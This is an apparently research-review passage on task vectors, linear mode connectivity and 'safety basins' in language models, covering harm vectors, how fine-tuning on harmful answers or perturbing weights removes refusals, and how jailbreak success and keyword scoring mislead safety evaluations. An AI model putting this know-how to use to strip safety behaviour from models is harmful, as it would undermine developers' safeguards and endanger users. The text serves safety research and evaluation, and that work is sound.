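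They then compared three set-ups on eight image-recognition tasks. The first used ordinary vectors in the ordinary model. The second put the same vectors into the linearised model, and the third fine-tuned the linearised model itself to get new vectors. For subtraction, they chose the α that lowered accuracy on the target task most while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. These are the averages for the smallest CLIP model:

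| Set-up | Accuracy with all eight vectors added | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary model, ordinary vectors | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| Linearised model, ordinary vectors | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Linearised model, its own vectors | 76.5% | 10.9% |

If ordinary fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, the second and third rows would be about the same. Instead, accuracy after addition was 14 points lower in the linearised model, so the nonlinear part of the model contributed a lot. But the linearised model was better at forgetting, and vectors trained for it were best at both. Linearity helps task arithmetic, but it isn't what makes it possible in ordinary models.

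Linearity is also not sufficient for combining tasks by adding weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that had random weights instead of pretrained ones. Fine-tuning the linearised version of such a network gave an average accuracy of 27.8% on single tasks. When they added the eight vectors, accuracy fell to 3.8%, slightly below the 5.3% of the untrained network. The effects of the vectors added up exactly, but each vector also changed the outputs on the other tasks' images.

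What the random networks lacked is weight disentanglement, the property that each vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs D₁ and D₂, it requires that

f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ + α₁τ₁) for every x in D₁

and likewise for the second task, while outputs on all other inputs stay as they were. On D₁ the output may depend on α₁ in any way at all, linear or not. To measure disentanglement, the researchers counted how often adding the second vector changed the model's prediction on the first task's images, and vice versa. Such changes were rare close to the starting weights and became common once both coefficients exceeded 1.

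Pretraining evidently produces this property, but it is unclear how. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) lists the roles of the pretraining data and algorithm as open questions. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. To first order, disentanglement means that τ₂·∇f(x; θ) = 0 for every x in D₁. They prove that this holds if the two tasks rely on entirely separate internal features, as recognising cars and recognising handwritten digits might, but acknowledge that such separation rarely occurs in practice.

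Disentanglement is a strong form of specificity, but its definition fits concepts such as harm or honesty badly because it assumes that each task has its own inputs. The same question can have a truthful or an untruthful answer, and an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Finding that the vectors for cars and digits don't interfere therefore gives little reason to expect that a harm vector will leave a model's honesty unchanged.

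### When two tasks are related

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a nonlinear transformer with only one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on one pattern in the input, and the correlation ρ between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns. The edited model has weights θ + τ₁ + λτ₂, where θ is the pretrained weights, τ₁ and τ₂ are the two task vectors, and λ scales the second.

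If the tasks are unrelated (ρ = 0) or aligned (ρ > 0), the model can do both when λ is at least about 1 − ρ. Aligned tasks need a smaller λ because the first vector already contributes to the second task. If the tasks are unrelated or contradictory (ρ < 0), a suitable range of negative λ provably removes the second task while keeping the first. If they are strongly aligned, the theorem gives no value of λ that removes one and keeps the other.

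Li and colleagues checked this on a larger image model with handwritten digits coloured red or green. Every task was to say whether a digit is odd or even. In the first task, colour was a strong clue to the answer. In the second, colour was uninformative, or gave the same clue, or gave the opposite one. For each pair they chose the best λ for doing both tasks, and separately the best λ for keeping the first task and losing the second:

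| Colour in the second task | Doing both: first / second task | Removing the second: first / second task |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 50.3% |
| Same clue | 95.6% / 92.5% | 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Opposite clue | 79.5% / 62.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% |

With the same clue, the best λ for removal was zero, so subtracting the second vector did not help. With the opposite clue, accuracy on the second task fell to 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have been answering mostly by colour. Much of the vectors' content was about colour, so a researcher who gave them all the natural name "odd or even" could not predict from it how they combine.

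Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for one of the Harry Potter books. The overlap between the model's text and that book fell by 37%. The overlap also fell by 35% for the other Harry Potter book and by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*, so the vector was hardly specific to the book it came from.

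A harm vector may face the same difficulty. If a model answers dangerous chemistry questions using much the same features as it uses for safe ones, subtracting the vector may damage both abilities. Subtraction can lack specificity when two behaviours share features, even if the dataset is well designed.

There are also guarantees for larger networks, but they are weak. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) add a weighted average of task vectors to the starting model, with weights that sum to 1. They show that the resulting model's loss on any one task exceeds the specialist model's by at most LC(1 + ε), where L limits the curvature, C limits the squared length of the vectors, and ε measures their overlap. This is a good reason to prefer short vectors that overlap little. However, they point out that the unedited starting model satisfies a slightly lower limit, LC, so the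 theorem limits the harm from adding task vectors but doesn't guarantee any benefit.

### Task vectors as gradients

A more direct link between arithmetic and training comes from Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. Suppose that fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with loss L and learning rate η. The task vector is then

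τ = −η∇L(θ)

and adding the vectors for two tasks gives

θ + α(τ₁ + τ₂) = θ − αη∇(L₁ + L₂)

Adding the weight changes from one gradient step on each of two tasks, starting from the same weights, gives the same result as one step of training on both tasks together. With more passes through the data, the results differ by a term proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, that depends on the curvature of the loss.

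In experiments on seven image datasets, the gradients from the first five passes through the training data had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first gradient. Merging models after one pass worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The exact result doesn't cover training with small batches or optimisers such as Adam, which most fine-tuning uses. The explicit bound on the error term covers simple feed-forward networks but not transformers.

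The equation shows that a one-step harm vector is the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the harmful dataset, starting from θ. The equation does not separate the harm in those texts from their format and topics.

It also makes subtraction a step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the dataset. Taking many such steps, with a fresh gradient each time, can ruin a model. On the smallest CLIP model, Zeng and colleagues report that gradient ascent cut accuracy to 2.7% on the target task but also to 0.3% on ImageNet. Subtracting a task vector left accuracy at 24.0% on the target task and 64.9% on ImageNet. Negation seems to work partly because it stops before the ascent does this much damage.

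### Does a task keep the same direction?

The gradient depends on the weights at which we calculate it, so a task's direction may change as a model trains. For a loss with constant curvature H, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns the gradient g into (I − ηH)g. Suppose the curvature is 5 along one axis and 1 along another, η is 0.1, and the gradient starts at (1, 1). Each step multiplies the first component by 0.5 and the second by 0.9. After ten steps the gradient is about (0.001, 0.35), so it has turned by nearly 45 degrees and points almost entirely along the second axis, even though the task is the same.

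Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this kind of drift by making models forget a task and then recover it. They trained a small transformer, with about 500,000 parameters, to copy, reverse, sort and add sequences of digits. They continued training on one task until the model got much worse at another, then retrained briefly on all four. The difference between the weights before and after this retraining gave them a known, useful vector to compare with other directions.

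The natural candidate for "the task's direction" is the small subspace that contains most of the variation in the task's gradients at one checkpoint. After 100 recovery steps, this subspace's overlap with the original subspace had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. The subspaces of different tasks overlapped by 0.11 on average, on a similar but not identical measure. A task's subspace therefore overlapped with its original only slightly more than different tasks' subspaces overlapped with each other, although all these overlaps were far above the chance level of about 0.00006.

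The drift also affected performance. With unrestricted recovery, the model got 30% of sequences exactly right on the forgotten sorting task. It got only 10% right when the researchers confined each step to the subspace measured at the checkpoint after the forgetting, and 7% when they used the subspace from before it.

They repeated the comparison with LoRA on GPT-2 and the smaller DistilGPT-2, in six runs. The subspace measured at the forgetful checkpoint contained about 15% of the recovery vector, and the subspace measured before the forgetting contained under 2%. A basis built from the first ten recovery steps contained 77%. Some overlap is guaranteed because the recovery vector is the sum of all 50 steps, but if the steps had been equally long and mutually perpendicular, the first ten would have contained only 20%. So recovery did follow a few directions, and the early steps revealed them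 much better than gradients at a fixed checkpoint did.

In the LoRA runs, however, gradient descent confined to the local subspace improved accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the 6.0 points from unrestricted descent. This suggests that a subspace can miss most of the path that training took and still contain another route to the same behaviour. The result therefore deserves more weight than Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko give it when they set it aside as an artificial test.

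Their findings also seem to conflict with the cosines above 0.8 in the image experiments, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues tracked the average gradient on one task during ordinary fine-tuning. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tracked the main directions of variation between batches, in models recovering from forgetting. Those directions can change even when the average gradient stays fairly steady.

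It is uncertain whether any of this holds for large models. The comparison between fixed subspaces and recovery steps rests on one family of toy tasks and two pairs of tasks with LoRA. In larger models, the researchers checked only whether a task's gradients occupy a small subspace. The gradients did in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least in the feed-forward layers, but in a 7-billion-parameter one the result was indistinguishable from the same analysis of random vectors. Recovering the ability to sort digits may also be a poor guide to how a concept such as harm behaves.

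Still, a direction that represents a concept at one checkpoint may not represent it at another. A harm vector calculated from a chat model could lose its effect, or have a different one, after the developer's next round of training. The effect can also carry over, since subtracting Hazra and colleagues' harm vector also made models fine-tuned for maths or code safer. A team that wants to reuse a vector should therefore repeat the tests on the new model, and ideally compare the old vector's effects with those of one calculated from the new weights.

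## What a low-loss straight path between two models shows

Weight arithmetic can be useful even when it is far from exactly linear, as long as the edited models work. For example, a model halfway between a chat model and its harmful fine-tune is not useful for studying harm if it can't write coherent sentences. To check whether the models in between work, researchers measure the loss (the error score that training lowers) at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two models have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution. Some researchers have also asked whether such a path means that the two models solve their task in the same way. If it did, a low-loss path would be evidence about what a weight difference represents.

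### Measuring the barrier

The points on the line between θ_A and θ_B are (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, which is the same as θ_A + ατ for α between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest value, over that range of α, of

L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)]

where L is the loss on some chosen dataset. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from one model to the other. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

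Suppose the two-weight network from earlier, y = w₁ · w₂ · x, has the target y = 2x, and the loss is the squared error at x = 1. The weights (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1) all have zero loss. Halfway between the first two is (1.5, 1.5), which outputs 2.25, so the barrier is 0.25² = 0.0625. Halfway between (2, 1) and (−2, −1) is (0, 0), which outputs 0, so the barrier is 2² = 4, even though those two models compute the same function. Flipping both signs in one of them doesn't change its behaviour, but it makes the two sets of weights identical and removes the barrier.

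The bracketed term matters when the endpoints differ in quality. Suppose that the loss on a set of harmful answers falls at a steady rate along the path, from 4 in a chat model to 2 in its harmful fine-tune. The barrier is then zero. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) instead subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses, which would give a barrier of 1 here. That works well for the runs of equal quality that the paper compares, but less well for a model and its fine-tune.

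### Why fine-tunes are usually connected

Researchers knew that curved low-loss paths join separately trained image models. Frankle's team wanted to know when a straight path would join them too. They trained an image-recognition network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies, and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

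When the two copies were made at the very start of training, the error along the straight path between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, even though both copies had begun with identical random weights. Copies made later were connected by a straight path with low error. ResNet-20, a small network, had to complete about 3% of its training before it was copied, and the larger ResNet-50 about 20%. Giving the later copies a full-length training run made no difference in the two networks where this was checked, so the result isn't due to their having less time to drift apart.

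Fine-tuning is an extreme case of shared early training, because all of pretraining comes before the split. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020) fine-tuned a pretrained image model twice on the same new pictures and found no barrier between the two resulting models. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights.

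The distance between two models partly explains the barrier between them. If the second derivative of the loss along the line never falls below −M, the barrier between two models a distance d apart is at most Md²/8. On clip-art pictures, the two fine-tunes were 178 units apart and the two from-scratch models 822, so for the same M the upper limit is about 21 times higher for the from-scratch pair. On chest X-rays, the distances were much closer to each other, at 200 and 255 respectively, but the fine-tunes also had far more similar internal features than the from-scratch models. In one of the network's middle blocks, feature similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.61 for the fine-tunes and 0.0004 for the from-scratch pair.

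Fine-tunes joined by a low-loss straight path can still have quite different task vectors. Each clip-art fine-tune ended about 157 units from the pretrained model. If both moved equally far and finished 178 units apart, the cosine between their task vectors was about 0.36, even though they learned the same task from the same data.

### Matching independently trained models

The sign flip in the two-weight example suggests that some barriers between independently trained models come from how their weights happen to be arranged. Reordering one model's units to best match the other's can remove the barrier, at least in wide networks.

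*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformer weights can change in more ways than the earlier changes to unit order and attention matrices without changing what the model computes. One can reorder a layer's attention heads, the parallel parts that move information between tokens. One can also rotate the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, if all layers use the same rotation. This works because the normalisation step between layers depends only on the list's length as a vector, which rotation doesn't change.

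They tried several ways to align pairs of small transformers trained from different random starts:

| Alignment | Barrier, image model on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering the residual stream but not rotating it | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

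A barrier of 0.41 multiplies a language model's perplexity by about 1.5, assuming the usual natural-log loss, so the GPT-2 models were nearly but not fully connected. The last two methods search for the alignment that gives the lowest loss near the middle of the path. Each endpoint still computes its original function, but because the search optimises for a flat path, finding one is a weaker result than finding one between two unmodified models.

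Larger models now give similar results. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) adjusted both models instead of only one. They reached near-zero barriers between language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers between models with billions of parameters. However, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that a barrier remained between small GPT-2-style models after alignment, and includes a proof that two optimisers can reach solutions separated by a barrier when the network is narrow.

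Fine-tunes of one checkpoint rarely need their units aligned, but alignment matters when moving a harm vector from one company's model to another's, because without it the vector would change the wrong units.

### Do disconnected models work differently?

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked what a barrier implies about how two models reach their answers. They define a model's mechanisms by which attributes of the input, such as an image's background, it is invariant to. A model is invariant to an attribute if randomly changing that attribute, and nothing else, does not raise the model's loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

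This definition of similarity is behavioural, and it depends on which attributes the researcher thinks to change. Two models that both rely on shape and ignore background count as similar even if their internal computations have nothing in common.

To create models with known mechanisms, the researchers added a small box to images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object. The box's position indicated the correct label. A network trained on such images learns to use the box because that is easier than recognising the object. The researchers compared these networks with others trained on images without boxes. For the test images, they removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it in place and swapped the picture underneath.

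No straight low-loss path connected a network that relied on the box to one that didn't, even after the researchers reordered the units. Curved low-loss paths did exist, but the loss along them stayed nearly constant only on the images used to find them, and varied on the altered images.

They then fine-tuned networks trained with boxes on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network generally stayed connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. A barrier also appeared when every original training image had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing else it could reuse.

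Lubana and colleagues turned this pattern into a training method. While fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes, they added two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the new weights and the old, and the other makes the network's features similar with and without the box. The table gives accuracy for networks first trained on data where 70% of images had boxes. The last column counts an answer as correct if it is the one the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

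| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, swapped picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Barrier term only | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |
| Feature term only | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| Both terms | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |

In the second row, forcing the network away from the region connected to its old weights almost ended its reliance on the box, without specifying what it should ignore. The method overshot slightly, since a correct box now lowered accuracy. The ordinary fine-tune had 75.8% accuracy on clean images but kept the old shortcut, and a safety team that tested only on clean images would have missed it.

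### The converse does not follow

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no linear path connects two models, even after allowing for symmetries, then the models have different mechanisms. Equivalently, models with the same mechanisms can always be connected in this way. They prove the conjecture only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The conjecture does not imply that connected models share a mechanism, and they say explicitly that their results do not rule out connections between dissimilar models.

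A linear example shows that two models can be joined by a straight path of zero training loss and still use different mechanisms. Let a model output y = w₁s + w₂b, where s is an object's shape and b is its background. Suppose the right answer is always s, and that s = b throughout the training data. Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only shape, while model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only background. The model a fraction α of the way from A to B outputs (1 − α)s + αb, which equals s on the training data, so the loss is zero along the whole path. On test images where s = 1 and b = −1, the right answer is still 1 but the output is 1 − 2α. The squared error therefore rises from 0 at model A to 1 at the midpoint and 4 at model B.

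A flat path might still rule out some differences between two models. In the simplified network, models that rely on different attributes can be connected only if the attributes are similarly complex, meaning roughly that reading the answer from each takes an equally intricate boundary. It is hard to see how to apply this to harm, because nobody has a measure of complexity for "complies with every request" or "wants to hurt people".

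Even the original conjecture is difficult to use in practice, because failing to find an alignment doesn't show that none exists. The later work on transformers suggests that symmetries other than reordering units can matter a lot, since allowing rotations lowered the image model's barrier from 0.45 to zero. A researcher who had tried only reordering might have concluded that the two models worked differently. Lubana and colleagues had mostly considered reordering, and thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter much for networks found by ordinary training.

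### Text classifiers that differ only by chance

The rule that fine-tunes of one checkpoint are connected also has exceptions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

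Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another can score well by checking only for shared words. A model that does this will wrongly predict that "The lawyer called the judge" follows from "The judge called the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. On a diagnostic set of such pairs, some copies did well and others badly, although all performed similarly on ordinary test sentences.

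Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst copies on these traps. Models within each group were well connected to each other, but barriers in the loss on ordinary sentences separated the two groups. To sort a larger set of models, they used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Group membership predicted performance on the traps much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. They found similar groups on a task of recognising paraphrases. Most models near the centre of a group moved further into it as training continued.

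Differences in unit order don't seem to explain these barriers, because when the researchers tried to match units within each attention head, the best match left them in place. It is less certain that the generalisation strategy itself causes the separation, because ordinary test performance also differed somewhat between the groups.

Connectivity predicted behaviour well here, but the setting was unusually favourable because all the models had the same data and objective and split into a few strategies. Connected models were still not interchangeable. On the path between two models that failed on the trap sentences, the loss on those sentences was lower in the middle than at either end, although accuracy did not consistently improve.

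### From connectivity to a concept

Connectivity is close to a precondition for task arithmetic. If there is a high barrier between a model and its fine-tune, adding half of the task vector gives a broken model, whose behaviour is little evidence about any concept. However, the line between the two models covers only values of α from 0 to 1, and subtracting a toxicity vector uses a negative α. Adding two vectors at full strength also falls outside the tested region, because the midpoint between two fine-tunes is θ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, not θ + τ₁ + τ₂. Subtraction and full-strength addition therefore each need to be checked separately.

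A flat path is weak evidence for a label. If a team fine-tunes one copy of a chat model on harmful answers and another on recipes, both will probably be connected to the original by a flat path. If 95% of harmful runs and 95% of harmless runs have such a path, finding one doesn't help identify which kind of run produced a vector. Models with clearly different behaviour can also be connected. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on linear connectivity to blend an "Instruct" model, which answers directly, with a "Thinking" model, which reasons at length first.

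A path may be flat even without a trained model at the other end. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, moved a very wide image network in a random direction, as far as the distance between two trained networks. Its accuracy barely changed, though it fell sharply when they moved it five times as far. Direction had a small effect. Moving a tenth of the way towards another trained network, after matching units, raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while a random step of the same size had no effect. Task vectors are usually short, so a team that reports a flat path along one should also report the path along a random vector of the same norm.

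A loss barrier can be more informative than a low-loss path. If two runs start from the same checkpoint, train on the same harmful data and end up with a barrier between them, they may have learned different things, as the BERT copies did. Calling both vectors "harm" would then require more evidence.

All of this depends on the dataset used to measure the loss. Most connectivity tests use general text or the training task, where safety behaviour barely affects the average loss. If one text in a thousand is a dangerous request, and the loss on those requests rises by 3 along the path and nothing else changes, the average loss rises by only 0.003. The path looks flat even though the model's responses to dangerous requests have changed greatly. Measuring the loss only on dangerous requests avoids this dilution, but the barrier formula can still hide the change because it subtracts any steady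 rise or fall between the endpoints. A model that becomes steadily more harmful from α = 0 to α = 1 has no barrier, so a team studying harm needs to measure the model's behaviour along the whole path.

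## Testing a direction by interpolation and extrapolation

To measure behaviour along the path, researchers build models at points on it and test each one. They often do the same beyond the two endpoints.

### Drawing the curves

Suppose a team has a chat model θ and a vector τ that it calls "harm". The team picks several values of α, such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2, and builds the model θ + ατ for each. Every model answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The team measures how often each model complies with dangerous requests, how well it does on unrelated tasks such as maths, and whether its answers are coherent. It plots all three against α.

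A single curve can miss side effects. The "evil" vector that Perin and colleagues tested, for example, also made Llama 3.1 worse at maths. The full set of curves would show whether a smaller α produces most of the evil behaviour with little loss of maths ability, or whether the two change together.

The harmful rates at α = 0 and α = 1 don't show whether τ is labelled correctly, because those settings only reproduce the two models the team started with. The team trained one of them to give harmful answers, so the harmful rate has to rise somewhere in between. If all the harmful training answers had been in French, the share of French answers would also have risen between α = 0 and α = 1, and the same kind of graph would support calling τ "the French direction".

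The experiment is informative where its result could have been different. The team can measure how behaviour changes between the endpoints, since it need not change in proportion to α. It can also test prompts unlike the training data, on which the fine-tuned model may behave normally. Setting α below 0 or above 1 tests models that no training run produced. The team can also add τ to a different model of the same architecture, as Hazra and colleagues did with their harm vector.

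### Steady changes that look sudden

A sharp jump in the harmful rate need not mean that anything sharp happened inside the model. Suppose that a model gives either a harmful answer, with probability p, or a refusal. The log-odds of the harmful answer are ln(p / (1 − p)), and suppose they rise steadily from −4 to +4 along the path:

| α | Log-odds | Harmful answers, sampled | Harmful answers, most likely answer only |
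|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.25 | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 100% |

About four-fifths of the rise in the third column happens in the middle half of the path. The last column describes a model that always gives its most likely answer, as in many safety tests. Each prompt switches from a refusal to a harmful answer as soon as its log-odds pass zero. The percentages in this column assume that log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 around the value in the second column. The resulting curve is close to a step, although the log-odds still change at a constant rate.

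The harmful rate can change a lot along the flat ends of such a curve. If the log-odds rise from −12 to −6, the rate grows about 400-fold, from 0.0006% to 0.25%, but a test with 80 prompts will most likely find no harmful answers at either point. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, for example, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no insecure answers. Establishing that fine-tuning had made them rarer took a few hundred thousand samples in total.

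A team should therefore report a log-probability margin beside the judged rate. For a given prompt, this is

margin(α) = ln P(compliant answer) − ln P(refusal)

where both texts stay fixed while α varies. The margin keeps moving where the rate is stuck near 0% or 100%, and needs no judge.

The margin can mislead because it depends on the chosen texts. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for only ten steps, and it learned to open with "Sure, here is". A margin based on that phrase could rise because the model had learned to start its answers that way, whatever it wrote next. Using several complete answers with different wording reduces the problem. The judged rate is still necessary because a margin between fixed texts doesn't show what the model would write.

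### The safety basin

The best-known curves of this kind come from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four chat models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, in random directions. They scaled each layer of the random vector to the length of that layer's weights, so a coefficient of 0.1 moves each layer's weights by a tenth of their length. These coefficients can't be compared with the α of a task vector, where 1 means the distance the weights moved during fine-tuning.

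Peng and colleagues gave the models 80 dangerous requests from AdvBench at 20 points along each line. Near the original weights, the models stayed about as safe as before, but further out their refusals disappeared abruptly. The researchers called the safe region a "safety basin". Accuracy on multiple-choice questions in algebra, history and foreign policy changed more gradually, and the researchers concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

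Later work suggests that much of this contrast came from the scoring. Peng's team searched each answer for refusal phrases, so every prompt counted fully or not at all. According to Chen and colleagues, the capability tests used likelihoods, which change smoothly. Chen's team found a smooth landscape with likelihood scoring, but when they scored generated answers as right or wrong, they found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge too. On coding, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.88 with its original weights. It still scored 0.74 when the typical random change to each weight was 0.004, but only 0.11 when the change was 0.0055.

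Chen and colleagues argue that basins are more than an effect of thresholds, because the wording of answers changes inside a basin while the final answer stays correct. This is weak evidence, since a threshold would produce the same pattern. A right-or-wrong score stays flat as long as the model's most likely answer is correct, whatever its wording.

Keyword scoring also goes wrong when a model stops making sense. Peng's team published Llama 2's answers to a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At −0.25, the model complied fluently. At ±0.5, it produced strings of unrelated words, which a search for refusal phrases counts as a successful attack. The pretrained version of Llama 2 caused the opposite error. When given the chat format, it sometimes repeated its safety instructions, and the search counted that as a refusal.

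A harmful-content classifier would probably label nonsense as safe. Suppose that at some large α, 60% of answers are nonsense, 30% comply and 10% refuse. Keyword search would give an attack success rate of 90%, and the classifier would give 30%. Among the coherent answers, the rate is 75%. It is clearest to report the percentages of nonsense, compliance and refusal at every α.

The edge of the basin is probably not an artefact of this kind. Llama 2 stayed fluent until the coefficient passed about 0.4 in either direction, and scores from a safety classifier followed a similar pattern. But the edge weakens a common argument for labels, because a large enough random change also destroys refusals. A model that becomes unsafe at a large α may just have left the basin, whatever τ contains.

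Random changes can also make a model look safer. Peng's team tried jailbreak prompts that researchers had optimised against the original weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and some small random changes to the weights made the prompts much less successful. Only four jailbreaks worked on the original Llama 2, so this test needs repeating with more. Still, a team that subtracts a harm vector and sees fewer successful jailbreaks should check that a random vector doesn't have the same effect.

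### Lines between trained models

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, which raised attack success on all 520 AdvBench requests from 0.2% to 95.4%. A second model, fine-tuned on the same examples plus 100 safe ones, stayed safe. They mapped safety on the plane through the original model and both fine-tuned models. The harmful-only run left the basin quickly, while the mixed run ended inside it.

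The mixed run is the more interesting of the two because the construction didn't guarantee its result. Its vector also comes from training on those 100 harmful examples, so harmful examples in the dataset aren't enough to justify the label "harm". However, the mixed run made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the safe examples weren't the only difference.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, compared two trained directions. Their alignment direction is a chat model minus its pretrained version, and their harmful direction is a harmful fine-tune minus the chat model. They measured how far they could move the chat model along each before it became unsafe:

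| Chat model | Tolerance, alignment direction | Tolerance, harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along the other direction. Yang and colleagues call this a "narrow safety basin".

Safety is expected to fall along the harmful direction, since that direction comes from training a model to be harmful. The short distance over which it falls is more informative, but it needs a comparison with random directions and directions from harmless fine-tuning, all of the same length. Safety is also expected to fall when moving back along the alignment direction, because moving by the whole difference gives the pretrained model, which has had no safety training. The directions in the plots were rescaled layer by layer, as Peng's team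 did, so a line along the harmful direction generally no longer passes through the harmful model.

Yang and colleagues go further and treat everything perpendicular to the alignment direction as a proxy for harm. They base this partly on measurements in Llama 2, where harmful updates had an average cosine of 0.00063 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for "random" vectors. They take the gap as evidence that the alignment direction contains real safety features.

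But 0.0085 can't be the chance level, which is about 0.00001 for a model of this size. The "random" cosines also hardly varied, whereas cosines with independent Gaussian vectors would scatter on both sides of zero. Yang and colleagues say they used Gaussian vectors for their plots of random directions, but not how they made the vectors for this comparison. Perhaps those vectors shared some structure, or the cosines are averages over small blocks of weights. In a block of roughly 10,000 weights, the chance level would be close to 0.0085.

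If the chance level is taken as 0.00001, the harmful updates overlap with the alignment direction about 65 times more than chance. The overlap is positive, so harmful fine-tuning moved the weights very slightly further in the direction that alignment had moved them, but it accounts for less than a millionth of the update's squared length. Harmful fine-tuning isn't alignment in reverse, because then the cosines would be close to −1.

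A direction can be perpendicular to the alignment direction without being harmful. Nearly all of the random directions that Peng's team tried must also have been almost perpendicular to it, and models stayed safe for some distance along them.

Yang and colleagues' training method penalises the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 to sort news articles, using data that was 10% harmful, the penalty cut harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left sorting accuracy at 84.3%. Harmful updates have almost no component along the alignment direction, so the penalty may be acting on nearly the whole update and working partly by keeping it small. Penalising the update's total length instead would test this.

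### The same distance in five directions

Chen and colleagues provide the comparison that the AsFT curves lack. They started from one 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and scaled every direction to the same length:

| Direction | What happened to the model |
|---|---|
| Random | Safety and other abilities held up within the basin, then collapsed |
| Towards the developer's long-context version | Much like the random direction |
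| Towards a fine-tune on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Performance fell over a shorter distance |
| Towards a fine-tune on harmful answers | Safety fell quickly, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up |
| Chosen by optimisation to do the most damage | All abilities were gone at the smallest step tested |

Moving the weights along the harmful direction damaged safety more than other behaviour, which supports the label "harmful" better than a fall in safety alone would. But the Alpaca direction also damaged safety more than a random direction did, although the Alpaca dataset had nothing to do with harm. A team that compared a harmful direction only with a random one could easily attribute the whole effect to harm, when part of it comes from training on any new dataset.

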